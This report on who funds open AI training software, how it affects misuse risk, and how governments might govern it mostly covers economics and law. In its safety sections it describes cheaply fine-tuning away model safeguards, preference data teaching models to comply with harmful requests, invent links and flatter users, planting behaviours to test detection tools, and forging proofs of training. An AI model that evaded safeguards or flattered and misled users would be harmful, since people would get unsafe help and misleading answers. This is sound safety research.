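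But computation may not be the main obstacle for every open project. When Feuer adjusted the rankings for computation, Snowball came first among comparable models, though not by a significant margin, and he calls the method immature. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model should provide a better test. Training it took about 60% of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2. If it is still much weaker than DeepSeek-V3.2 after post-training, the most likely causes are its data and post-training, which more pretraining chips alone would not fix.

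## Why do companies give away training software?

Companies wrote most of the free frameworks described so far and pay the engineers who maintain them. Few of these companies earn most of their money from training software, so their reasons for giving it away depend on what else they sell.

### Software that sells chips

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Training software and chips are complements.

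Suppose 100 laboratories want to train a model, and each needs $10 million of chips, on which the chip maker earns $7 million in profit. If the software is free, all 100 go ahead and the chip maker earns $700 million. If it charges $1 million for the software and 20 laboratories drop out, it earns $8 million from each of the other 80, or $640 million. Charging raises its profit only if fewer than one laboratory in eight drops out. A company that sold only software would charge, because it would earn $80 million instead of nothing.

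Now suppose another company owns the software and charges the $1 million. The chip maker then gets 80 orders and earns $560 million. A free alternative would win back the other 20 orders, which would earn the chip maker another $140 million, so it would profit from writing one for any amount less than that.

Nvidia fits this account well. In *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, a January 2026 Interconnects interview, the Nvidia vice president called Nemotron, the company's family of open models, "a business decision" and not charity. He gave two reasons. Nvidia has to train large models itself to know what chips to design, because its customers keep the relevant findings secret, even from Nvidia. And when more people build AI, Nvidia has a chance to sell more chips.

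Nvidia first wrote Megatron for a narrower purpose, to prove that its hardware could train transformers, the design behind today's language models. Catanzaro recalled that when the transformer appeared in 2017, other companies claimed this was impossible. His team gave little thought to whether outsiders could use Megatron. After many complaints, Nvidia put more work into it, and four of its teams now share the engineering.

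Nvidia's actions mostly match these statements. About 500 people work more or less full-time on Nemotron, many of them on making training run fast. Nvidia also publishes pretraining data, despite the legal risk. Catanzaro says the company can be this open because it sells systems and doesn't depend on the model for income.

Catanzaro also says that Nvidia welcomes competition, but the company's record on this is mixed. Nvidia's licence allowed the developers of Finland's Poro to train it on AMD chips with software derived from Megatron. But CUDA, the layer beneath Megatron, is not open source, and as of 2024 its licence forbade users to reverse-engineer its output to run it on other companies' chips. The Nemotron licence also has a defensive clause. According to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, users of Nemotron 3 Super lose their rights if they sue Nvidia over patents or copyright, or remove the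 model's safety guardrails without replacing them.

Google has a similar motive for MaxText, since it rents out TPUs. Its retraining of Olmo 3 showed possible customers that a recipe written for Nvidia chips also works on Google's. But Google also sells access to Gemini, and it hasn't published Gemini's training data or recipe, though it does release smaller open-weight models. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others signed an open letter defending open-weight AI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic didn't sign. All three sell access to leading closed models, while Nvidia gains if models are cheap and plentiful.

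### Meta and the PyTorch Foundation

Meta doesn't sell chips or cloud computing on any large scale, so the hope of selling more of either explains less of its decision to give away PyTorch. It uses PyTorch for its own research and products and would have to maintain something like it anyway. Because the code is public, outsiders find bugs, chip makers adapt it to their hardware at their own expense, and new employees already know how to use it.

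In 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* says the aim was open decision-making by a diverse board. The first board had members from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, several of which compete to sell AI computing. A company is more likely to invest in a common standard if no rival can control it.

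By February 2026, the PyTorch Foundation (2026) had 33 member organizations and also hosted DeepSpeed, vLLM and Ray, which many of the reinforcement learning frameworks rely on. Nine more members joined in October. According to the PyTorch Foundation's *Announcements*, two of the three that joined at the top level, Nebius and Nscale, rent out AI computing. So they too sell something the software runs on.

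The foundation only partly protects PyTorch from a change of mind at one company. It acknowledges that it couldn't keep up its automatic testing without the engineers and hardware that members such as Meta, AMD and Nvidia contribute. It hopes that courses and certificates will become a lasting source of income. It also doesn't oblige anyone to keep paying for a particular tool, as users of torchtune found when its developers moved on.

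Meta's openness about models has been less steady. In the Catanzaro interview, Nathan Lambert said that Mark Zuckerberg made an excellent case for open models with Llama and then changed his mind. Lambert also doubts that complements were ever a strong reason for Llama. He writes in his newsletter, *Interconnects*, that the argument is hard to follow through on and that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models. PyTorch has lasted longer, probably because it saves Meta money every year whether or not outsiders' models succeed.

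### DeepSeek and reputation

In February 2025, DeepSeek published several infrastructure programs in one week. They included DeepEP, which moves tokens between chips in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models; DualPipe, which reduces idle time in pipeline parallelism; and a fast file system. DeepSeek doesn't make chips, and its competitors could use all of this code.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, explained the policy to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024, saying that secrecy gives only a temporary lead, that the company's real advantage is its team, and that engineers find it rewarding when others build on their work. On this view, publishing is partly a way to recruit. This is hard to test, because nobody outside the company knows who would have joined a more secretive DeepSeek. But talent plausibly matters more to such a company than code. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, whom Lambert (2026) quotes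 in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, blames the weakness of American open models on a lack of skilled people rather than a lack of money.

DeepSeek also held a lot back, including its complete training framework and its training data. In April 2025 it explained why it wouldn't publish its whole inference engine, the software that runs finished models. The engine was based on an old copy of vLLM and closely tied to the company's own cluster, and a small team couldn't maintain it for outsiders. DeepSeek offered to contribute separate pieces to existing projects instead. Similar engineering reasons probably apply to many internal frameworks. A company may keep its version private simply because cleaning it up would take months.

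DeepSeek gives away software and still charges for its service. At the end of its week of releases, it published figures that implied a theoretical profit of more than five times its computing costs. The real profit was lower because many users paid nothing or got discounts.

### Free tools that bring in customers

Hugging Face gives away libraries and charges for hosting, computing and business accounts. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times the company's revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), so Nvidia offered about $720 per user for a company with revenue of about $8 per user.

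So free tools attracted an enormous number of people but little money from each. A buyer who wanted only the subscriptions would be unlikely to pay that price. Nvidia presumably values Hugging Face's influence over where people build AI, which fits the complement argument. Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder and that users wouldn't need Nvidia chips. The purchase was still pending in mid-November, so nobody can yet tell whether Nvidia will keep that promise.

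Newer training companies use free tools to advertise their skill. Arcee began in 2023 by adapting open models for business customers and released tools along the way, according to an account of a 2026 panel by the conference organizer AI Engineer. Prime Intellect, which publishes the prime-rl framework, helped Arcee train its own models and works with Nvidia on Nemotron. A customer who has tried the free framework may pay for chips, environments or help with a difficult training run. These companies have good reason to keep the tools working, but only while the tools bring in business.

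### Ai2 loses much of its Olmo team

Ai2 has no product to sell, so its openness depends on donors and grants. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in March 2026. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi soon joined Microsoft. GeekWire found that by May at least ten former Ai2 people had done the same, including the core of the Olmo team. They went to a group building Microsoft's own advanced models. Publishing everything had made the team's skill visible to employers who could pay more and offer far more chips.

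Ai2's funding was changing too. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who started Ai2. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's annual budget with grants for individual proposals, and that it would probably favour practical applications over open foundation models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that it was still developing its own plans. The fund's entire $3.1 billion, if spent on computing, would equal about four weeks of Anthropic's recent spending.

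These events raised doubts about whether Ai2 would keep training large models from scratch. Lambert, who left later in the year, added to those doubts in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He expected Ai2's research culture to survive what he called "the rebuild", but wrote that open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been. Ai2 replied that it had lost only a few people, that its mission had not changed, and that it had just switched on a new cluster. It also had full funding for all its 2026 programmes.

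Ai2's releases since then are mixed evidence on whether it has given up on large models. Its news from August to November is mostly about applications such as satellite images, cancer research and climate. Google gave it about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits for a climate model, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*. But Ai2 also released Olmo-core 3, which an institute that had given up on large models would be unlikely to build. On 30 November, it began a week of four more open releases with Olmicro, its set of small base models. Ai2 is clearly still doing open research, but we can't be sure it will train a successor to its 32-billion-parameter model until it has finished one.

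### Who pays, and for how long?

| Funder | What it pays for | How long the commitment lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Megatron, Nemotron and half of Ai2's $152 million project | Five years for the Ai2 project; otherwise as long as Nvidia chooses |
| US National Science Foundation | The other half of the Ai2 project | Five years |
| Fund for Science and Technology | Ai2's general work | All of 2026, then proposal by proposal |
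| Huang Foundation | Chips for Marin's largest run | One run |

Companies contribute the most to open training software. Assuming Nvidia's 500 Nemotron staff each cost $300,000 a year, the company spends $150 million a year on them, about as much as the Ai2 project will receive in five years. Companies can also afford to support users. Lambert said in the Catanzaro interview that he was glad Ai2's code wasn't more popular, because its researchers had to answer users' questions themselves and couldn't have handled more.

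Philanthropy can pay for work that no company has a reason to publish, such as a complete record of a training run, but it may depend on a few people. Public money usually comes for a fixed term and doesn't depend on sales. It is also scarce, and in Ai2's case it made up half the funding, with Nvidia providing the other half.

Nvidia or the Huang family backs much of the open work described here, so that work is vulnerable to changes at one company. On 12 November 2026, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive with immediate effect. The finance chief, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looked for a successor, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*.

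Lambert thinks Nvidia still has a financial interest in open models, because if a few large customers come to dominate AI, they could design their own chips and cut into Nvidia's profits. But he expects the generous funding under Huang to end while the company concentrates on deliveries. His own nonprofit needs such funding, but others agree with him. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report in which one investor fears "a much more concentrated world of model providers". In the same report, a senior figure at a leading AI company calls Huang an enemy of the frontier laboratories because he wanted models to become a commodity.

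Catanzaro's two reasons suggest which parts are safest from cuts. Nvidia will need to train large models for as long as it designs chips for them, but it could do that privately. Megatron helps customers use the chips they buy, so cutting it would hurt sales quickly. Releasing Nemotron's data and weights, donating chips and investing in startups benefit Nvidia more slowly and less certainly, so a new chief executive could cut them without losing sales that year.

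### A public good, or a tie to one vendor?

Published code is close to a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Its owner can stop maintaining it but can't take back copies that others already have. Ai2 argues that without open models and tools, fewer teams could run experiments and a few companies would set the technical direction of the field.

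The less generous explanation is that free software gets people used to one company's hardware. Nvidia did this deliberately with CUDA. Catanzaro was a student at Berkeley in 2006 when Nvidia's chief scientist came to recommend CUDA. He rewrote part of his program in about 15 minutes, found that it ran about 200 times faster than on an ordinary processor, and gave up the other kind of chip he had been using. Newer features can make switching harder. By January 2026, Nvidia was pretraining its larger Nemotron 3 models in 4-bit arithmetic, which its recent chips do especially fast, and was building the method into Megatron. A laboratory that adopts the method can move only to other chips that handle 4-bit arithmetic well.

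Teams do switch chips, but it takes work. Google had to rewrite some of the software when it retrained Olmo 3, and so did Marin when it moved to Nvidia chips. PyTorch makes switching easier, so Nvidia's competitors have a strong interest in improving it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs.

Each reading is therefore right about part of what companies give away. The model code, data and recipes are useful to everyone and can move to other hardware with some work. The routines that make training fast are much harder to move. This makes no difference at first to a new team renting Nvidia chips, but it starts to matter when Nvidia raises its prices or a government offers the team time on a supercomputer with AMD chips.

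## Does wider training ability make AI more dangerous or safer?

For now, free pretraining software adds little to what a malicious group can do, because the group can download a better model than it could train. The software has also let outsiders run safety experiments that otherwise only large companies could have run. The stronger worries are about what happens as training gets cheaper.

### What would a malicious group need?

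A group that wants to misuse a language model can use a released one as it is, train a released one further, or train its own from scratch. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, then trained the finished models further to test their safeguards. Training one from scratch took about 15,600 GPU-hours on H100s, or $46,000 at the November 2026 price. Training a finished one further took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100. Even at $46,000 each, their models were weaker than free open-weight models of the same size.

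*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible users of released weights into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organizations with resources like the original developer's. A single professional team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and many ordinary users can then download the altered version without the skill to make it themselves.

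Free software for fine-tuning matters more for misuse today than free software for pretraining on thousands of chips. A malicious group would need to pretrain its own model only if no released model had the ability it wanted. That could happen if developers stopped releasing strong models or kept the relevant knowledge out of them.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open model is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, web search or older software. A model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds none. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it:

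1. Name the threat, the attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list, and six were incomplete. They also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images, because open image models could depict specific people, ran on ordinary laptops, and had already been used to harm people.

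The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when models were much weaker. More recently, the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, initially held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of dual-use risks. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

By this measure, fully open models such as Olmo add very little risk of misuse, because stronger open-weight models are already free. But if each new release is 5% riskier than the one before, every release looks acceptable, even though ten of them raise the risk by 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the total increase in risk from time to time, as well as the increase from each release.

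### Falling costs and the leaders' advantage

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chips do more arithmetic per dollar and better methods need less arithmetic. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that this has two effects. More people can afford any given capability (the access effect), and everyone, including the organizations that spend the most, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

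Suppose that over two years chips become twice as cheap per operation and methods come to need a fifth as many operations. Training costs then fall by a factor of ten. Suppose too that a large laboratory can spend $1 billion on a model, a startup $10 million and a small group $100,000, and that these budgets never change. Capability X costs $10 billion at the start, and the more advanced capability Y costs 100 times as much:

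| Year | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Who can newly afford what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $1 trillion | Nobody |
| 2 | $1 billion | $100 billion | The laboratory can train X |
| 6 | $10 million | $1 billion | The startup can train X, and the laboratory Y |
| 10 | $100,000 | $10 million | The small group can train X, and the startup Y |

The startup matches the laboratory's old model in year 6, but by then the laboratory has a better one. If X is dangerous, society has four years to prepare before the startup can build it, and eight before the small group can. Pilz and colleagues call the time before a dangerous capability reaches malicious or irresponsible people the critical period.

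Releasing weights shortens that period far more than falling costs do. If the laboratory published its model in year 3, the small group would get X seven years earlier.

Leading laboratories' more capable models may not protect anyone if attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give an example from biology: a weaker model might help design a pathogen for which even a very capable model fails to find a cure.

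Events since 2023 fit both effects. Between 2019 and early 2026, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell roughly tenfold every two and a half years. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b beat GPT-4 with less than a quarter of its estimated training computation, but OpenAI released the stronger GPT-5 in the same month.

The simple version of the model fits less well in other ways. It assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues rightly drop all three assumptions later in the paper. The leaders' budgets have grown enormously, and the gap between Apertus and Kimi K2.5 shows that methods and data aren't equal either. Most importantly, almost everyone who now has a model better than GPT-4 on their own machine downloaded it instead of training it, so the critical period has usually lasted months rather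 than years.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Developers usually add safeguards after building a model, by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. A little further training can often undo this, because the model still has the harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tried to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start.

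They used GPT-NeoX to train several models on 550 billion tokens each, mostly from the DCLM web corpus. The models differed mainly in what the team removed from the text. Software searched each document for about 6,200 terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another filter used a small classifier late in training to put harmless documents back. Even when the team applied the classifier throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

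To avoid handling dangerous material, the team tested related but harmless knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a harder version without answer options to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

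The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly disabled the safeguards the team had added after pretraining, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge. A company that adapts an open model for honest purposes could therefore remove ordinary safeguards by accident.

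This is the best evidence so far that an open-weight model can have a lasting safeguard, but the protection is limited:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in the prompt. Another safeguard helped with this, but no model withstood further training and supplied information together.
- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abuse.
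- The models were small, and 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. The team thinks that good data would be harder to get than computing time, and notes that the papers and questions it used had cost over $200,000 to put together.

This experiment compares models that differ in their pretraining text, so nobody could have done it with downloaded weights. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs. Several leading companies have mentioned filtering their own data, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that none has published precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

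Data filtering also bears on the access effect. If most developers filtered their data, pretraining ability, which hardly matters for misuse today, would matter more, because anyone who wanted the missing knowledge in a model would have to collect the text and add it, or train a new model without the filter. Free frameworks and falling costs make training a new model cheaper every year.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour to training examples

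Other safety research needs open post-training data rather than new pretraining. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, Dolci contains about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The company wanted to predict what a model would learn from these pairs before training it on them.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran the pairs of preferred and rejected answers through a model and broke its internal activity down into recognizable features, such as refusing a request. They predicted that training would strengthen the features that were more active in the preferred answers. When they then trained the model, their predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much features changed across the whole dataset, and 58% for behaviour tied to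 particular kinds of prompt.

One prediction was that preference tuning would weaken the model's safeguards, and it did in all four models tested, which had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. In some training pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. *Where do LLM values come from* found the same pattern in a separate test of Olmo 3 7B, which became safer during supervised fine-tuning and less safe during preference tuning.

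The most reliable remedy was to subtract points during training from answers that showed the unwanted feature. This increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the general improvement. Narrower faults were harder to fix. Preference tuning had also taught one model to invent web links on sensitive topics and to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions. The remedies reduced such behaviour on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant, and some invented links remained.

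The method also found things that nobody would have tested for. One group of preference pairs favored stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. After preference tuning, the model readily wrote such stories.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes an earlier experiment on OLMo 2 7B, which had learned to comply with some harmful requests it used to refuse. The researchers ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how likely each was to have caused this, changed the data and repeated the training:

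| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 most suspect pairs | 63% | None on three tests |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in suspect pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at school mathematics |
| Remove answers by 4 of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% | None in school mathematics |

Ranking the pairs took about 12 H100-hours, or roughly $35, so almost any developer could afford to check its data this way.

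Refusals may be unusually easy to trace to the training data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that in Olmo 3 7B, many broad habits came back even after the researchers filtered the fine-tuning data, with refusal the main exception. Their best guess is that the habits that came back appear whenever training makes the model act like an assistant, rather than coming from a few bad examples.

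Open post-training also improves the tests of safety tools. Researchers often plant an odd behaviour in a model to see whether their tools can detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers could add the behaviour to Google's Gemma only after Google had finished training it, but they could build it into OLMo's original post-training because that process is open. They found that how easily tools detect a behaviour depends strongly on how the model acquired it. A tool that detects behaviour added after training may therefore do worse on behaviour that arose during normal training.

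Releasing Dolci openly helped spread its fault as well as expose it. Other developers use the dataset, and Ai2 can't make them adopt a corrected version. Still, a closed dataset with the same fault would have affected its owner's customers without giving outsiders any way to find the cause. Ai2 quotes Goodfire researcher Leon Bergen as saying the team "didn't have to guess" which part of the training was responsible.

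### Is it safer to have few developers or many?

The strongest argument against spreading training ability is that a single careless developer can cause a disaster. If each developer able to build a dangerous model had a 2% chance per year of releasing it recklessly, the chance of at least one such release in a given year would be about 10% with five developers and about 64% with 50. Once the weights are released, nobody can recall them, and others can train away most safeguards.

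Agreeing to stop also gets harder as the number of developers grows. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause would probably work only while few organizations have the dangerous capability. Even if every leading laboratory refused to deploy a kind of model it couldn't control, falling costs would eventually let someone else build one.

Tse and colleagues partly disagree. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. Z.AI sells its own models and releases their weights, so it has an interest in this judgement. Experience with past models is also weak evidence about much more capable ones.

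Limiting this ability to a few developers also has dangers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the owner of a closed model alone decides what it may do, and that this matters more as people rely more on models for information and communication. If most products use the same few models, they can all fail at once. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that affected a huge number of computers because they used similar processors.

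Wider training ability only partly addresses the concentration of power in AI. Because of the performance effect, the richest developers keep their lead and can use it to tie customers to their products. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that open models are unlikely to reduce chip makers' market power. Outsiders do gain the means to check developers' claims, and a weaker model to fall back on if a supplier cuts them off.

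The benefits of fully open training look larger than the added danger at present. Fully open models are well behind others that anyone can download, and research on them has found real faults and a promising safeguard. This argument doesn't apply to an open-weight release that matches the best closed models, because there may be no free equivalent and a mistaken release can't be undone. It also won't apply to small projects forever. If a seriously dangerous model ever costs only $100,000 to train, a project won't be safe just because it is years behind the leaders.

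## Can governments control AI through training software?

A government that wants to limit who can train large models has to control something that training requires. Free training frameworks are a poor choice because anyone can copy them and US export law doesn't restrict published software. Chips are a much better choice. Frameworks could still help developers who want to prove what they have trained.

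### Four tests for a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than the other things AI needs. Governments can find large clusters of chips (detectability), owners can keep people from using the chips (excludability), inspectors can count them (quantifiability), and few companies make them (supply chain concentration). The paper rates chips high on all four, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two.

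Training frameworks do about as badly as algorithms:

| Test | Chips | Training frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts | A copy fits on a memory stick |
| Excludability | The owner can cut a user off at any time | A downloaded copy keeps working |
| Quantifiability | Count the chips and multiply by their speed | One copy is as useful as a thousand |
| Supply chain concentration | One company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips | A few groups maintain the main ones, but anyone can copy and change the code |

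The strongest argument for controlling AI through training frameworks is that their supply is concentrated. Most open frameworks use PyTorch, and each new chip needs new code, so a few companies could cause trouble for users by withholding updates. But users could maintain the old version themselves or switch to Google's JAX. Nvidia is the only supplier of CUDA, the closed software layer beneath these frameworks. But CUDA is useful only to people who have Nvidia chips, so controlling it would add little to controlling the chips.

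### What the law covers in December 2026

The Export Administration Regulations govern exports from the United States, including software. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software falls outside these regulations once its owner has made it public without restricting further sharing. Posting it on the internet is enough, so frameworks such as Olmo-core and TorchTitan are exempt. The exemption doesn't cover some encryption software, or files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

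The encryption exception is left over from a long fight. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. In the 1990s it still required a licence to export strong encryption software, and several people sued. The State Department had let the engineer Philip Karn export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code, and a federal judge upheld that decision in 1996. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech, but the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

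By then the government had freed most public encryption source code from export controls, partly to accommodate open-source development, through a January 2000 rule (Federal Register, 2000). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, such code is now free of control once its publisher emails a notice. The Supreme Court never ruled on the question. A licensing rule for training frameworks would probably end up in court too, and it's hard to say who would win.

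European and Californian laws put duties on model developers, with thresholds based on training computation. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it, test it for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. Below that threshold, developers who release a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence don't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The Act also exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from a duty to help companies that build high-risk systems with them, so a framework's maintainers have almost no duties.

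California's SB 53 applies to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), it mainly requires developers to be transparent, report incidents and not make false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Rahman also describes a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would ban pretraining runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

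The plan for Marin's largest model, which Huxiu put at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compares with these limits as follows:

| Rule | Threshold | Marin's planned run |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.7 times the threshold |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 27% of it |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.7% of it |

No fully open model has reached the European threshold. Apertus 70B came closest, at 63% of the threshold, so a training run only 1.6 times as large would cross it. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B is well above it, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

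### Limits on publication

The Commerce Department could try to add training frameworks to the exceptions for encryption and gun files, so that US developers would need a licence to post new versions. This would slow open work at American companies and universities, but existing copies would remain available, and developers elsewhere could continue from the last free version. ByteDance and Tsinghua University already maintain two of the main reinforcement learning frameworks in China. Sastry and colleagues raise the concern that limits on information mostly hold back people who obey the law. Nvidia would have reason to object, since free software helps it sell chips.

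US policy has recently moved away from export controls on model weights. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a January 2025 rule that controlled exports of closed (unpublished) model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. Unpublished weights are much easier to control than public code because their owner can still keep them secret.

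Secrecy can work for unpublished methods. If a laboratory finds a way to train a model with half the computation and tells nobody, competitors must discover it themselves or hire someone who knows it. Leading laboratories already keep some methods secret for commercial reasons. A government could ask them to keep more secret, but that would restrict a few companies' research and have little effect on the software that open projects already have.

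### Licence conditions

The owner of a framework could allow people to use it only if they report large training runs or avoid training certain kinds of model. BigScience set similar conditions for a model when it released BLOOM under a licence that forbade a list of harmful uses.

A licence condition of this kind might influence companies that have lawyers and something to lose, but not a criminal group. To enforce it, the owner would have to discover a violation and sue, possibly in another country. The owner also couldn't apply it to old versions. The Apache licence, which many frameworks use, grants permission irrevocably, so anyone who disliked the new terms could build on the last version released under the old ones.

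A badly written condition could also remove the export exemption, which requires that people be free to share the software further. A clause limiting who may receive copies would violate that requirement, but the effect of a clause limiting only how people use them is less clear. Software subject to the export regulations doesn't always need an export licence, but a university project would have to find out whether its software did.

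### Reporting and proof of training

Frameworks already record most of what a regulator would want to know about a training run, including its size, speed and number of chips. A framework could add up the FLOP and send a report when the total passed a threshold. But users have the source code and could delete the few lines that do this, so automatic reporting would miss the people a government worries about most.

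Proof of training is more promising because it doesn't require trusting the developer's software. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a version called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. An inspector picks some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each one, and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The framework can publish a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it is saved, so that the inspector can detect any later changes to it.

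Marin's 535-billion-parameter run took about 390,000 steps, which would make 390 segments of 1,000 steps. Suppose an inspector repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If a share f of the segments is false, the chance of picking at least one false segment is approximately:

1 − (1 − f)²⁰

If a tenth of a training run's segments are false, rerunning 20 chosen at random has an 88% chance of including at least one false segment, but the chance is only 18% if one in a hundred is false. Rerunning 20 segments would take about 5% of the run's computation and cost roughly $250,000 on rented H100s at 40% model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Storing all the checkpoints would take about 3.3 petabytes at 16 bytes per parameter.

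The inspector also has to decide how closely the repeated steps must match the original run. Google's repeated steps matched closely on the same chips, but a different kind of chip would give slightly different parameters. Allowing for such differences also leaves some room for cheating, and researchers have since found ways to forge proofs that pass the original test. Stanford's Levanter makes a run exactly repeatable on the same hardware, which would allow a much stricter check.

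Even a perfect proof covers only the runs that a developer declares, so an inspector who verifies one run learns nothing about an undeclared run on a different cluster.

### Duties on cloud providers

Most AI developers rent their chips, so cloud providers are well placed to notice a large training run. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring providers to identify their customers and report very large uses of computing power. If a customer broke the law, the provider could also cut off that customer's access, which the maintainer of a training framework cannot do.

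The US began imposing a duty of this kind on 19 November 2026, though for a narrower purpose. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from getting around chip export restrictions by renting chips in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence.

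"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's rating in these units is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

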